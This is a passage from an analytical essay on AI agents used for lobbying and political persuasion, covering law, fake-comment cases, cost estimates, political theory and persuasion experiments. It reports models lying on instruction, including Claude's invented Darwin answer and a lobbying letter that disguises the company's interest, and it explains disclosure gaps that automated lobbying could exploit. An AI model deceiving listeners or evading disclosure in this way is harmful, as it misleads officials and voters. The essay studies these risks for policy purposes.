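| A friend asks a legislator for her vote, unpaid | Lawful | Lawful |
| A flat fee for facts and arguments | Valid | Allowed |
| A flat fee for personal solicitation | Void | Allowed |
| A success fee for personal solicitation | Void | Banned |

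The third row is puzzling because Swayne and modern legislators disagree about the success fee. Swayne thought it made an already bad bargain worse, since the hope of a percentage inflames the agent's greed, but he would have condemned the bargain without it too. Modern legislators think the fee itself is what should be forbidden. On their view a lobbyist who gets paid either way is safer, so a persuader indifferent to the outcome is preferable to one whom the sponsor has given a stake.

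The bans are closer to *Marshall*, because they assume that a lobbyist paid for winning has more reason to use any means available than one paid by the hour. But a claimant with no money may be able to hire help only by promising a share of the proceeds, so a ban leaves her worse off than a corporation that can pay by the month. A ban also removes the incentive to search on which Dewatripont and Tirole's model depends, though AI agents don't need that incentive.

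Legislators also make exceptions for selling goods. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Contingency fees prohibited* exempts people who sell to the state and normally work on commission. Perhaps a salesman's stake worries legislators less because everybody expects him to have one.

Regulators have had to decide how indirect a stake can be and still count. In 1988 a law firm proposed to lobby to win a client a state contract and, if it succeeded, to do the legal work on that contract for a flat fee. Maryland's ethics commission treated the later work as a prohibited success fee, according to Whiteford's *Beware of Contingent Fee Restrictions When Your Association Hires a Lobbyist*. A deployer with a similar agreement would be in the same position. Every lobbyist hopes that a satisfied sponsor will come back next year, so that vaguer stake is harder to forbid.

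Two kinds of stake could escape these rules. North Carolina provides that "no individual" may lobby for a success fee, which may not cover a company that charges by results for its software's work. The bans also apply only to payment, so they don't cover a deployer that gives its agent a stake by training it on which messages won votes, as El and Zou did.

### Teachout's history and its critics

*Trist* belongs to a long line of similar cases, which the law professor Zephyr Teachout traces in *The Forgotten Law of Lobbying*. Until the 1950s American courts treated paid lobbying as a civic wrong and refused to enforce contracts for it, according to an abstract of her draft posted on the Election Law Blog. Some states made it a crime. People could petition the government or share their views with officials, but they couldn't sell that right, which one court said was not "vendible".

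Teachout argues that there has been no historical consensus on a First Amendment right to lobby, and that the old judges' reasons can still help to decide which kinds of lobbying deserve more protection. In an earlier article, *The Unenforceable Corrupt Contract* (2011), she considers whether legislatures could limit the enforcement of contracts that they are not allowed to ban. That would mostly hurt lobbyists like Child, who have to collect their money after the work is done, because a deployer that takes payment in advance would not need a court to enforce the contract.

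Some who share her dislike of the lobbying industry don't accept *Trist*. Levine, who once lobbied for the reform group Common Cause, rejects the ruling in *The Supreme Court Reflects the "Degeneracy of the Times"* but defends the old norm against selling influence. I think this is the more plausible position for human lobbyists, since a group of tenants who can't all travel to the capital ought to be able to pay someone to go.

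Whether the Constitution protects lobbying is less settled than people on either side often assume. *The Power of K Street*, by Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, states as fact that the right of petition protects lobbying in the United States. This assumption is common, but the legal scholar Maggie McKinley writes in an abstract on the Election Law Blog that the Supreme Court has never resolved the question.

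Richard Hasen, another legal scholar, proposes to defend regulation on the ground that lobbying harms the economy. City Ethics' *Winter Reading* describes two decisions in which courts struck down restrictions on lobbyists because preventing corruption didn't justify them, and Hasen doubts that the courts would have accepted political equality as a justification either. If he is right, Americans who want to limit lobbying by AI agents will have trouble defending those limits on the ground that rich sponsors can buy more of it, which is the complaint that fits best.

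### What the clients are buying

Swayne assumed that a lobbyist sells either arguments or influence. Political scientists and economists have tried to find out which, and the answer affects how much of the job an AI agent could take over.

Researchers have puzzled over why lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be a waste if their job were to change minds. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, propose that lobbyists mostly help legislators pursue aims they already have. In their theory, a lobbyist gives chosen legislators a "matching grant" of policy information, political intelligence and labour.

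Suppose a legislator has 40 staff hours a week for two causes she likes equally, trams and school meals, and spends 20 on each. A tram lobbyist then offers an hour of research and drafting for every hour her office spends on trams. Trams now get 40 hours of work, while school meals still get 20. She may even move more staff time to trams, because each hour spent there now yields two hours of work, although the lobbyist hasn't changed her opinion of either cause.

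On this theory, people who care about school meals have a complaint even if the legislator whom lobbyists help does not. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who campaigns against money in politics, has drawn that conclusion. Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011) quotes a summary of his argument: such help isn't available to every cause, so representatives drift, without being bribed, towards the parts of their agenda that moneyed interests share. Teachout similarly complains in *Original Intent* that lobbying puts the public's ability to petition on a "pay-to-play scale".

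There is also good evidence that clients pay for access. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the revenue the lobbyist brought in fell immediately by 24%, and the fall was long-lasting. This separates access from expertise, because a lobbyist whose old boss leaves the Senate loses a contact who takes her calls but still knows as much about tax law as before.

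Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi used federal lobbying records to compare contacts with expertise in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014). They treated a lobbyist's campaign donations to a politician as a sign of a connection. When politicians moved to new committees, the lobbyists connected to them tended to follow them onto the new subjects. A lobbyist who sold only knowledge of health care would have had little reason to switch to defence. But they also found a group of experts whom even politicians of the opposite party listened to. Lobbyists were paid a premium more consistently for connections than for expertise.

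An AI agent can supply much of the expertise in Hall and Deardorff's theory, and can supply the labour very cheaply. An early demonstration was John Nay's *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023), in which an OpenAI model judged whether bills in Congress mattered to particular companies and drafted letters to the sponsors of those that did. The model did better than always answering that a bill was irrelevant, which its predecessor had failed to do, though this is a very easy test by the standards of 2026. OpenAI now bans the use of its models for lobbying.

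AI agents, however, have no former boss in the Senate. Lobbyists in Ackley's *Lobbyists Flirt with AI While Remaining Cautious of its Promises* predicted that their work would still depend largely on human relationships. They have an interest in believing this, but the 24% figure suggests they have a point. An agent working alone would be limited mostly to facts and arguments, the part of Child's work that Swayne approved of. A lobbying firm can combine the two by having a person get the meeting and an agent prepare everything said in it.

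Cheap labour from AI agents might even reduce lobbyists' influence. If the legislator's own office can have an agent do the research on school meals, the free work the tram lobbyist offers is worth less to her.

### Conviction, candour and conflicts in lobbyists' codes

Lobbyists' professional codes are voluntary and have little to do with personal conviction. Under the code of ethics of the American League of Lobbyists, a trade body that has since changed its name, members should be truthful with officials and advance the client's interests vigorously, but they don't have to believe in the client's cause. Lobbyists also have no cab-rank rule, so one who works for a tobacco company can't say, as a barrister could, that she had to take the job.

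The code of conduct for the European Union's register of lobbyists is more specific about candour. It requires lobbyists dealing with EU institutions to give their name and registration number, and to say whom they represent and what interests they are promoting. An AI agent could easily do this at the start of every message.

The tram agent would have more trouble with the rules on conflicts. Under the American code, a lobbyist should avoid arguing for a position while also representing a client who takes the opposite position on the same issue. The agent does this on Monday and Tuesday. The usual reasons for the rule are that a person can't forget what one client has told her in confidence, and may put less effort into the case she likes less. A deployer can keep two copies of an agent from sharing information, so the first reason is weaker for AI, provided that the deployer's staff can't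 read both sides' plans. The second reason may be just as strong for AI, given how unevenly GPT-4o argued the two sides of the feminism question. A sponsor would want to know before paying if the agent was likely to argue its side less well.

### Whether an AI agent's messages count

The main federal law on lobbying is the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which requires lobbyists, or the organisations that employ them, to register and report. The U.S. Code's *Title 2—The Congress* defines a lobbying contact as an oral or written communication to certain federal officials, on behalf of a client, about matters such as legislation, regulations or government contracts. The definition expressly includes electronic messages and doesn't require a human to write them. It excludes congressional testimony and comments filed in public proceedings, so machine-written comments on a proposed regulation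 wouldn't count. The tram agent's messages wouldn't count either, since they go to voters and concern a city measure.

The duty to register depends on having a lobbyist, defined as an "individual" who is paid for services that include more than one lobbying contact and who spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying. "Individual" almost certainly means a human being, because the law elsewhere lists individuals separately from corporations and other organisations. A firm counts as a lobbying firm only if it has at least one such lobbyist. If a deployer's agent emails the whole Senate and no employee meets the definition, nobody has to register, despite the many lobbying contacts.

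The 20% rule creates a gap even where people stay involved. A company's public affairs officer who spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week on research, drafting and calls about legislation is a lobbyist, because that is 30% of her time. Her company must register if its lobbying costs more than $16,000 a quarter. If an agent takes over the research and drafting, she may need only four hours, or 10%. Unless a colleague qualifies as a lobbyist, the company can then stop registering, even if it contacts officials more often than before.

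Firms staffed entirely by people can already fall into this gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) describes a law firm where two lawyers work for the same client. One makes lobbying contacts but spends only 15% of her time for the client on lobbying, while the other spends 25% but contacts nobody. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm needn't register for that client.

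A prosecutor could reasonably argue that a person who sets an agent running makes every contact it sends, just as a person who uses a word processor is still the author of her letter. It is harder to argue that the agent's hours should be added to her own, because she didn't work them.

The company must disclose more if it has a registered human lobbyist. The guidance counts payments to outside contractors as lobbying expenses, so the total would presumably include the agent's cost. But the reports name the individuals who lobbied, and a reader couldn't tell that software had sent most of the messages.

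The act also does not go as far as Grier wanted in making advocates appear in their true character. A person who lobbies an official in person or by phone must name the client if the official asks. For written contacts, the rule requires disclosure only where foreign interests are involved. An agent could therefore write to a congressional office all year for an American company without having to name the company under this rule.

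Registered lobbyists mostly follow the rules. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) estimates that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94% of quarterly reports. But GAO, Congress's auditor, isn't required to look for organisations that should have registered and didn't, so we would learn little about unregistered agents from its annual check.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 would cover many of the cases that the lobbying law misses. It applies to anyone who carries out political activities in the United States at the direction or request of a foreign principal, such as a government, party or company. It covers attempts to influence the public as well as officials, and it has no 20% rule. A "person" under the act can be a company, so a deployer whose agent texted American voters for a foreign government would probably have to register itself and label the messages,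 whether or not any employee wrote a word. The act has exemptions, including one for many private foreign clients whose lobbyists register under the 1995 act instead.

The EU Transparency Register, which the European Parliament, Council and Commission run jointly under a 2021 agreement, is also based on organisations and activities. It covers people and bodies that try to influence EU policy or legislation, including through communication campaigns, and firms that lobby for others must list their clients. An agent can't register, but its sponsor and deployer can, and using software doesn't change whether their activity counts. The register is weak because registration is mainly a condition of certain kinds of access, such as meetings with commissioners, which a sponsor that only wants to send messages doesn't need.

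Nay asks how American disclosure law should change for AI. The simplest change would be to require the sponsor or deployer to register once its systems have made more than one contact and its spending passes the existing threshold, regardless of how many hours any human worked. Congress doesn't seem likely to do this soon. It has shown little interest in extending the law to cover what clients spend on influencers, public relations and paid grassroots campaigns. Federal lobbying revenue passed $5 billion in the first year of Donald Trump's second term, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media 'Unlobbyists' Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026), and that figure leaves out most of this spending.

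## Machine-written letters and comments to public officials

American agencies usually have to invite public comments on a new regulation and consider them. Anyone can send one without registering as a lobbyist, which allows citizens with no money to take part but also allows a sponsor to pose as thousands of citizens. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality, the principle that broadband providers should treat all internet content equally. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, concluded in a 2021 report that nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to Law & Crime.

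The biggest sponsor, an industry group called Broadband for America, paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repeal. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that the group hired six "lead generators", firms that collect people's contact details, to offer rewards such as gift cards to people who agreed to have a comment sent in their name.

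Many of the firms invented commenters or stole real people's identities. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* traces one order from a political consultancy through a second company to a small advertising firm in California. That firm reported that its adverts had won over more than 1.5 million people, but it had copied about 1.4 million of the names from a stolen database posted online and most of the rest from an earlier campaign. Another fake comment used the name of Kenneth Langsam, who had been dead for seven years.

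Three of the lead generators paid a total of $4.4 million to settle with the attorney general. The broadband companies paid no penalty because she found no evidence that they had direct knowledge of the fraud, although the organisers had ignored warning signs.

This case suggests that a persuader with no stake in the outcome can still have a motive to deceive. The lead generators gained nothing from the repeal, and the three that settled had worked on more than 100 other campaigns. They cheated because they had to deliver comments and too few real people had agreed to send them. A persuader's fee can depend on how much it produces even when it doesn't depend on the outcome, as it would for a deployer that charges by the letter.

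The comments were meant mainly to help the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, carry out a repeal he already wanted. The industry group hoped to give him "volume and intellectual cover". This fits Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbyists mostly help officials do what they already want to do, although here the help was fabricated public support.

A college student on the other side, who supported net neutrality, also cheated by using a simple script to submit seven million comments, according to the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Neither campaign needed a language model, and the comments were repetitive: only 6% of all the comments were unique, and seven texts accounted for 38% of the total. This crudeness made the manipulation easy to detect, and Kreps and Kriner say it foiled the manipulation, but the FCC repealed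 the net neutrality rules anyway.

### The gas heater vote in southern California

In June 2025 the air-quality regulator for much of greater Los Angeles rejected, by seven votes to five, rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Its staff had estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The regulator's board usually receives a handful of comments on an item, but before this vote it had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. Public records and the regulator's staff confirm the number of emails and that they came through CiviClick, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology's reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation.

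That headline overstates what has been established. Canary Media reports that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has since denied using AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. The board was also under other pressure. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge the rules in court, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting complained about the cost of new appliances. Even so, people inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote.

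More seriously, some of the people named as senders may not have known about the emails. The regulator's security team contacted a small sample of them and got five replies. Two people said they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of false emails could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and the regulator said it couldn't draw a firm conclusion. Matt Klink, the consultant who took credit for the campaign, did not answer questions about who had paid for it.

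In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate two alleged AI "astroturf" (fake grassroots) campaigns aimed at air regulators, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club had supported the southern California rules at issue. More is known about the money in a dispute around San Francisco. Green's *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (2026) reports that Chevron gave $150,000 to a group that opponents accuse of using AI to fight a rule favouring heat pumps. The group claimed victory when regulators recommended a delay.

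### Whether officials can tell

Well before these disputes, Kreps and Kriner tested whether officials could spot machine-written letters. In 2020 they asked students to write letters to state legislators on six subjects, including gun control and taxes, from the left and the right. They gave 12 of these letters to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, as examples and had it write hundreds more. Then they sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by the model, to about 7,200 legislators and counted the replies.

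Legislators answered 17.3% of emails written by students and 15.4% of those written by an AI model, according to *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023). The gap was statistically significant but small. Response rates were almost the same for emails about guns and health. The model's rate was lower for emails about policing, reproductive rights and taxes, but only by about four percentage points.

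A reply shows that an office took an email for a constituent's, but not whether the email changed a vote. Some legislators also recognised GPT-3's emails as fake. One noticed a "Rebecca Johnson" who described herself as a single father, and others represent districts so small that they can recognise a false name. But GPT-3 is very weak by 2026 standards, and a sponsor's agent could now check its letters for such mistakes and add accurate local detail.

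Officials pay attention to letters partly because writing one takes effort. Suppose a legislator knows from experience that one in ten of the constituents who care strongly about a bill will write to her. If she receives 50 letters, she can estimate that 500 people care strongly, and if she receives 200, she can estimate 2,000. A sponsor who adds 150 believable machine-written letters to 50 real ones therefore raises her estimate from 500 to 2,000. Once she realises this can happen, she has reason to discount letters even when all 200 are real, so the sponsor also harms constituents who wrote their own.

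Software that detects AI text would not solve this. Kreps and Kriner mention detectors that are close to 90% accurate. If a model wrote 2,000 of 10,000 letters, a detector that was right 90% of the time on both kinds of letter would flag 1,800 of them, along with 800 that people had written. It also couldn't tell whether a letter came from a constituent invented by a sponsor or a real one who had asked a chatbot to tidy her English. Some agencies are considering such screening, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026).

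### What 10,000 letters cost

Three years ago, it was still unclear whether a model could do a lobbyist's paperwork. John Nay's *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* tested a model that correctly judged whether a bill was relevant to a company in 75.1% of 485 cases, compared with 70.9% for always answering "no". The model also wrote letters, including an odd one on behalf of Alkermes, a drug company, that endorsed a bill to make the government's Medicare programme negotiate drug prices.

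Nay then told the model to seek changes that would raise the company's profits and to present them as serving broader purposes. The next letter asked the negotiators to consider research and marketing costs for the sake of fairness. The model had no profits to protect and hid the company's interest only because Nay told it to.

Companies now sell letter-writing software as an ordinary campaign service. CiviClick's website offers AI help with writing custom letters that don't read like form letters, and its rival Speak4 also advertises its use of AI. A rough calculation shows that the writing itself now costs almost nothing.

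This cost comparison assumes a letter of 97 words, the average in a set of real letters to American officials that *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023) used. It assumes that a person takes 15 minutes to write the letter and earns $15 an hour, the rate for online participants in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). The model is Claude Fable 5, at its launch price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The letter comes to about 130 tokens, and the instructions might take 500.

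| How the sponsor gets 10,000 letters | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| People write them | 2,500 hours at $15 | $37,500 |
| Firms fabricate comments, as in 2017 | 49 cents each, with few distinct texts | $4,900 |
| A model plans each letter before writing it | 1,000 extra tokens out per letter | $615 |
| A model writes them straight off | 5 million tokens in, 1.3 million out | $115 |

The model's letters cost about a cent each, and letters written by people cost over 300 times as much. Even if people needed only five minutes per letter, their letters would cost $12,500 in total. Smaller models are cheaper than Fable 5, so the true gap may be wider. Only the 2017 figure includes the cost of finding people to sign the letters.

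### The argument from refusal

A cause needs many voices to look popular, and until recently a sponsor who wanted letters written had to find people willing to write them. People refuse more often when they dislike the cause, so hiring them to promote an unpopular one costs more. Their reluctance limited what money could buy, even where no law did, and one argument about persuaders with no stake is that they remove this limit.

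Suppose a sponsor spends $1 to ask someone to write a letter and pays her $3.75 if she agrees. If one person in ten agrees, the sponsor must ask ten people for each letter and spends $13.75. If the cause is so disliked that only one in a hundred agrees, a letter costs $103.75. In general, a letter costs *w* + *a*/*p*, where *w* is the writer's pay, *a* is the cost of asking and *p* is the share of people who agree. An agent that argues any side on the same terms always agrees, so *p* is always 1 and public dislike of a cause no longer affects the price.

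The history of letter campaigns supports only part of this argument. Refusal clearly mattered in 2017, since the lead generators would have had little reason to steal names if enough people had said yes. But one willing writer could always draft a form letter for millions, and the student with the script needed no one else's help. Clevinger said his company contacted more than half a million people to get its 20,000 messages in southern California. If all the messages were genuine, about 4% of the people it contacted took part. Getting people to agree has always been harder than writing the letters, and a model can't consent on a constituent's behalf. Refusal therefore still limits sponsors wherever officials check that the people named on letters agreed to send them.

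People's refusal to write is also a crude safeguard, because they turn down good causes as well as bad ones. A campaign to house released prisoners might struggle to find any local resident willing to write for it. The cab-rank rule protects barristers' clients from that kind of refusal, and a group that its neighbours despise could want the same rule for letter writers.

Developers could train their models to refuse some causes, as some human writers did. But a sponsor turned away by one human writer could try another, so a cause ran out of writers only when many of them found it distasteful. A single developer's refusal might reflect only its own politics or fear of bad publicity.

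### Equal influence

Political philosophers disagree about what is wrong when a rich sponsor has more influence than other people. In a 1987 essay on political equality, Ronald Dworkin distinguished a person's *impact*, the difference she makes by her own vote, from her *influence*, which includes the difference she makes by persuading others. He thought democracy doesn't require equal influence. A respected doctor may sway more people than her neighbour does without wronging anyone. He argued that if a billionaire's influence is objectionable, the fault lies in the unjust distribution of wealth behind it.

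On Dworkin's view, a sponsor could fairly win over a regulator with a good argument, provided it came by its money fairly. But 20,000 letters show the regulator how many people object, which is closer to counting votes than to arguing. An agency isn't supposed to decide by counting objections, but a large number may well impress it. A sponsor who invents letter writers has in effect faked their impact, which even Dworkin's fairly permissive theory doesn't justify.

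John Rawls went further than Dworkin, arguing in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that the political liberties must have "fair value", meaning that citizens with similar talents and motivation should have roughly the same chance to influence policy, whatever their class. One of his reasons was that the public political process has limited space, so people with more money can crowd out the rest. An official's inbox is an example. One person would need more than eight working weeks to read 20,000 emails at a minute each, and a letter from someone with asthma could easily get lost among them.

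Rawls allowed motivation to affect political influence. A shopkeeper who spends her evenings campaigning for a tram line may fairly have more influence than a resident who stays at home. Paid letters weaken the link between motivation and influence, because their number depends on the sponsor's budget rather than on how many people care enough to write.

Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that because people understand their own interests better than other people's, and tend to favour their own, citizens need a fair chance to make their case in public discussion as well as an equal vote. If only one side can afford to put its case thoroughly, officials may misjudge what the other side stands to lose, even if every letter they read is honest and accurate and every signature is real.

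Niko Kolodny argues in *Rule Over None* (2014) that democracy matters because we have to live under common decisions, and when some people have more opportunity to shape those decisions, the rest are made subordinate to them. This objection applies even when the decision is a good one. A tenant could object to her landlord's greater power over the city council even if he used it to get her a tram.

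A sponsor might answer that arguments don't subordinate anyone, since the official is free to reject them. That seems right about a single well-argued letter, but less so when one side's letters take up most of the official's reading time.

None of these four theories makes the persuader's motive decisive. If a billionaire paid ten thousand sincere believers to write, they would crowd out other people just as an agent would. An agent's indifference matters for political equality mainly because it makes the supply of persuaders easy to expand, since a sponsor will run out of believers before it runs out of copies of a model.

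### Harm to the public without much harm to any listener

The philosophers Benn and Lazar (2021) argue in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* that critics of digital persuasion focus too much on its effects on individuals. They were writing about targeted adverts, newsfeeds and recommendation systems, which rarely change anyone's behaviour very much. They are concerned about "stochastic manipulation", in which each attempt will probably fail but many attempts together influence a whole population.

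If the tram agent manipulates 100,000 voters and has a 1% chance of changing each vote, it will change about 1,000 votes, which could decide the measure. Benn and Lazar deny that it has gravely wronged any of those voters. They reason that a failed attempt to manipulate someone is nearly as wrong as a successful one with the same odds. If the 1,000 were wronged as seriously as someone the agent was almost certain to sway, the other 99,000 would be wronged nearly as seriously, which is hard to believe. The more serious problem is that a few people can exercise so much power over everyone else.

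They add that such influence does damage even when it doesn't work. They compare it to suspecting that some of your fellow citizens are Cylons, the robots in *Battlestar Galactica* that look human and can be reprogrammed from a distance. You might stop trusting what people tell you even without knowing how many Cylons there are. Similarly, the air-quality regulator still can't say how many of its 20,000 emails were genuine, so even the people who did write may not be believed.

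Conversational agents somewhat weaken the claim that individuals have little to complain about. In Frantzi and colleagues' study of attitudes to feminism, GPT-4o moved people by nearly one point on a ten-point scale in ten minutes, more than one would expect from an advert. By Benn and Lazar's own reasoning, the more reliably an agent can manipulate a listener, the stronger her individual complaint becomes.

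Benn and Lazar also disagree with Kolodny's view that each subordinated citizen has a complaint against inequality. They say that no individual is entitled to a particular distribution of power, so a society has to decide together which distribution it wants. If they are right, a developer can't make political persuasion legitimate just by treating every listener well or getting her consent. The developer also can't decide for the public how much influence each side should have. Benn and Lazar recognise that this is awkward, because technology companies are best placed to restrain automated influence, but giving them that task would increase the power that made the influence objectionable.

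In *Sophistry on Steroids*, McKenna compares AI persuaders to the Sophists of ancient Greece, who taught paying pupils to argue either side of a question, and calls both "arguers for hire". McKenna considers their lack of a stake a lesser problem, since people who do have a stake often lie to protect it. The main concern is the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of reasons available to a society in its discussions, which would ideally contain a representative sample of the good arguments on each side. AI can produce arguments in enormous numbers, and only a handful of companies can afford to build the best models, so McKenna fears that a few actors will determine which arguments everybody hears.

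This combines developers and sponsors, who ought to be considered separately. Few companies can build a leading model, but almost anyone can rent one, as the $115 letters show. A developer that served the tram's supporters and opponents equally well would have no more control over the debate than a paper mill that supplies both campaigns. A developer's power comes from choosing which jobs to refuse and from its model arguing one side better without being asked. Sponsors' power comes from their budgets, and would remain even if there were a thousand developers.

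### Whether cheap agents help people without lobbyists

Nay hoped that automation would make lobbying more affordable, particularly for non-profits and ordinary citizens. This possibility is the best reply to the argument from political equality. A tenants' association that could not afford a lobbyist can now get a bill summarised and a competent letter drafted for less than the price of a stamp.

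Suppose the association has $500 and a property company has $500,000. At the human price of $3.75 a letter, the association can buy 133 letters and the company about 133,000. At the model's price, the association can buy around 43,000 and the company around 43 million. The company can still buy a thousand times as many, so if officials are swayed by each side's share of the letters, the association has gained nothing. If officials mainly want to hear each side's best case once, the association has gained a great deal, because it can now easily afford one good letter. If the number of letters makes officials stop reading them, the association may be worse off than before, since the company can still send a lobbyist whom the officials know.

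Early signs of that last outcome have appeared in Ireland. The Office of the Commissioner for Environmental Information hears appeals from people who have asked public bodies for environmental information. In April 2026 it stopped taking appeals by email after receiving AI-written submissions that were long, irrelevant or full of mistakes, according to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026). People must now use a web form or the post. One official worried about accessibility, and another pointed out that anyone could paste AI text into the form.

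The office told TheStory.ie that it had no evidence of automated appeals. Many of these submissions may therefore have come from the people cheap agents are meant to help, though the agents seem to have served some of them badly. The €50 fee for each appeal deters mass filing, since a sponsor would need €500,000 to file 10,000 appeals, however little the writing cost. But the fee deters poor people first.

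*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that interview a person and then speak for her in a discussion with other people's agents. The agents had to agree on how to divide an AI safety budget among four priorities. In a trial with 746 people, most preferred to take part in the discussion themselves, but they preferred sending an agent to giving their views to a single AI that decided alone. Sending an agent closed 82% of the gap in perceived fairness between the single AI and taking part themselves.

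In 5,947 further discussions on behalf of simulated people, an agent pulled the budget closer to its person's wishes if that person had told it to write more, cooperate less or ask for specific numbers. Of the five models, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least, although the differences were smaller when all the models came from Google's Gemini family. A citizen with a worse model or less skill at instructing it would therefore be at a disadvantage.

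Anthis and colleagues gave each person one agent and each agent one message per round, so no sponsor could win by sending a thousand agents. An open inbox has no such limit. An agency could set one by accepting a single comment from each verified resident, but it would then have to ask everyone for identification, including tenants who don't want their landlord to find out what they wrote.

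## Paid people and AI models given the same persuasion job

Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people and AI models the same persuasion job in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. A sponsor might prefer to hire people for such a job, because a bonus for success gives them a reason to try harder. That effort might be expected to matter most in conversation, where the persuader can respond, unlike in a letter.

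Researchers recruited 1,242 people in the United States and assigned some to take a quiz and others to act as persuaders. Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers each. On each question, most quiz takers chatted for two or three minutes with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, while a control group worked alone. For each question, persuaders were randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one, and only they knew which.

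Everyone received £5 for taking part. The 50 most persuasive people got another £10, so the human persuaders had a stake in what the quiz takers answered, while Claude did not. Quiz takers could also win £10 for accuracy, which gave them a reason to resist bad advice.

| | Claude, no reward | People, bonus for success |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz takers chose the persuader's side, all questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |
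| When the persuader argued for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| When the persuader argued for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Accuracy when steered right (70.2% alone) | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Accuracy when steered wrong (70.2% alone) | 55.1% | 62.4% |

Some questions asked for forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. Nobody knew those answers yet, so in the first three rows, a forecast counts as "right" if it continued a recent trend.

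The study had no group of human persuaders on flat pay, so we can't tell how much the bonus helped. But Claude, which got no reward, did better than the people who could earn the bonus, so a sponsor can get effective persuasion from an AI agent without giving it a stake.

Claude also did not need a motive of its own to lie. Its prompt described the quiz as a role-playing game in which lying was fine and to which the quiz taker had consented. When it had to deny that Darwin sailed on the *Beagle*, it said the ship was the *Endeavour* and claimed to remember this from a history of science class. A human persuader with the same task, who lied for a chance at £10, said that Darwin sailed on the "terrier" and claimed to have read his letters. Claude lied because its prompt told it to, which is evidence against the idea that indifference makes an agent honest.

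### Fading, a second model and better opponents

Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank by roughly one percentage point per question during the quiz, from about 13 points on the first question to about four on the tenth. The decline came from questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who had resisted one of its false claims became harder for it to persuade afterwards, which didn't happen with human persuaders. Listeners who deal with the same persuader repeatedly can apparently learn something about its reliability, but a voter who has one conversation with the tram agent doesn't get that chance.

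In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, the researchers replaced the forecasts with questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories. DeepSeek beat people at steering quiz takers towards wrong answers but not towards right ones. It raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 17.5 when it argued for a wrong one. Part of that imbalance may exist because quiz takers working alone already got about 70% right, which left more room for accuracy to fall than to rise. Claude's small advantage with right answers stopped being statistically significant when the researchers dropped the 12 easiest questions.

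The trivia quiz has other limits as a test of persuasion. Few people mind being wrong about a ship's name, and the researchers did not check whether the quiz takers still believed the false answers a month later. The human persuaders were also ordinary members of an online panel, with no particular talent for persuasion.

For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much stronger human opponents for the AI and paid them more. Persuaders argued for policies by text with people in the UK, who rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The table shows how far ratings moved, on average, towards the persuader's side, compared with a non-political chat.

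| Persuader | Pay for success | Movement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | £10 for the top tenth | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Prizes of up to £1,000 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | The same prizes, plus about £8 per conversation | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | The same prizes, plus about £8.50 per conversation | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | The same prizes, plus about £10 per conversation | 9.7 |
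| AI models | Nothing | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies they expected to argue best and had about eight paid hours to prepare. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still lost.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. A bigger success fee can make people prepare more thoroughly, but it can't make them write that fast. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

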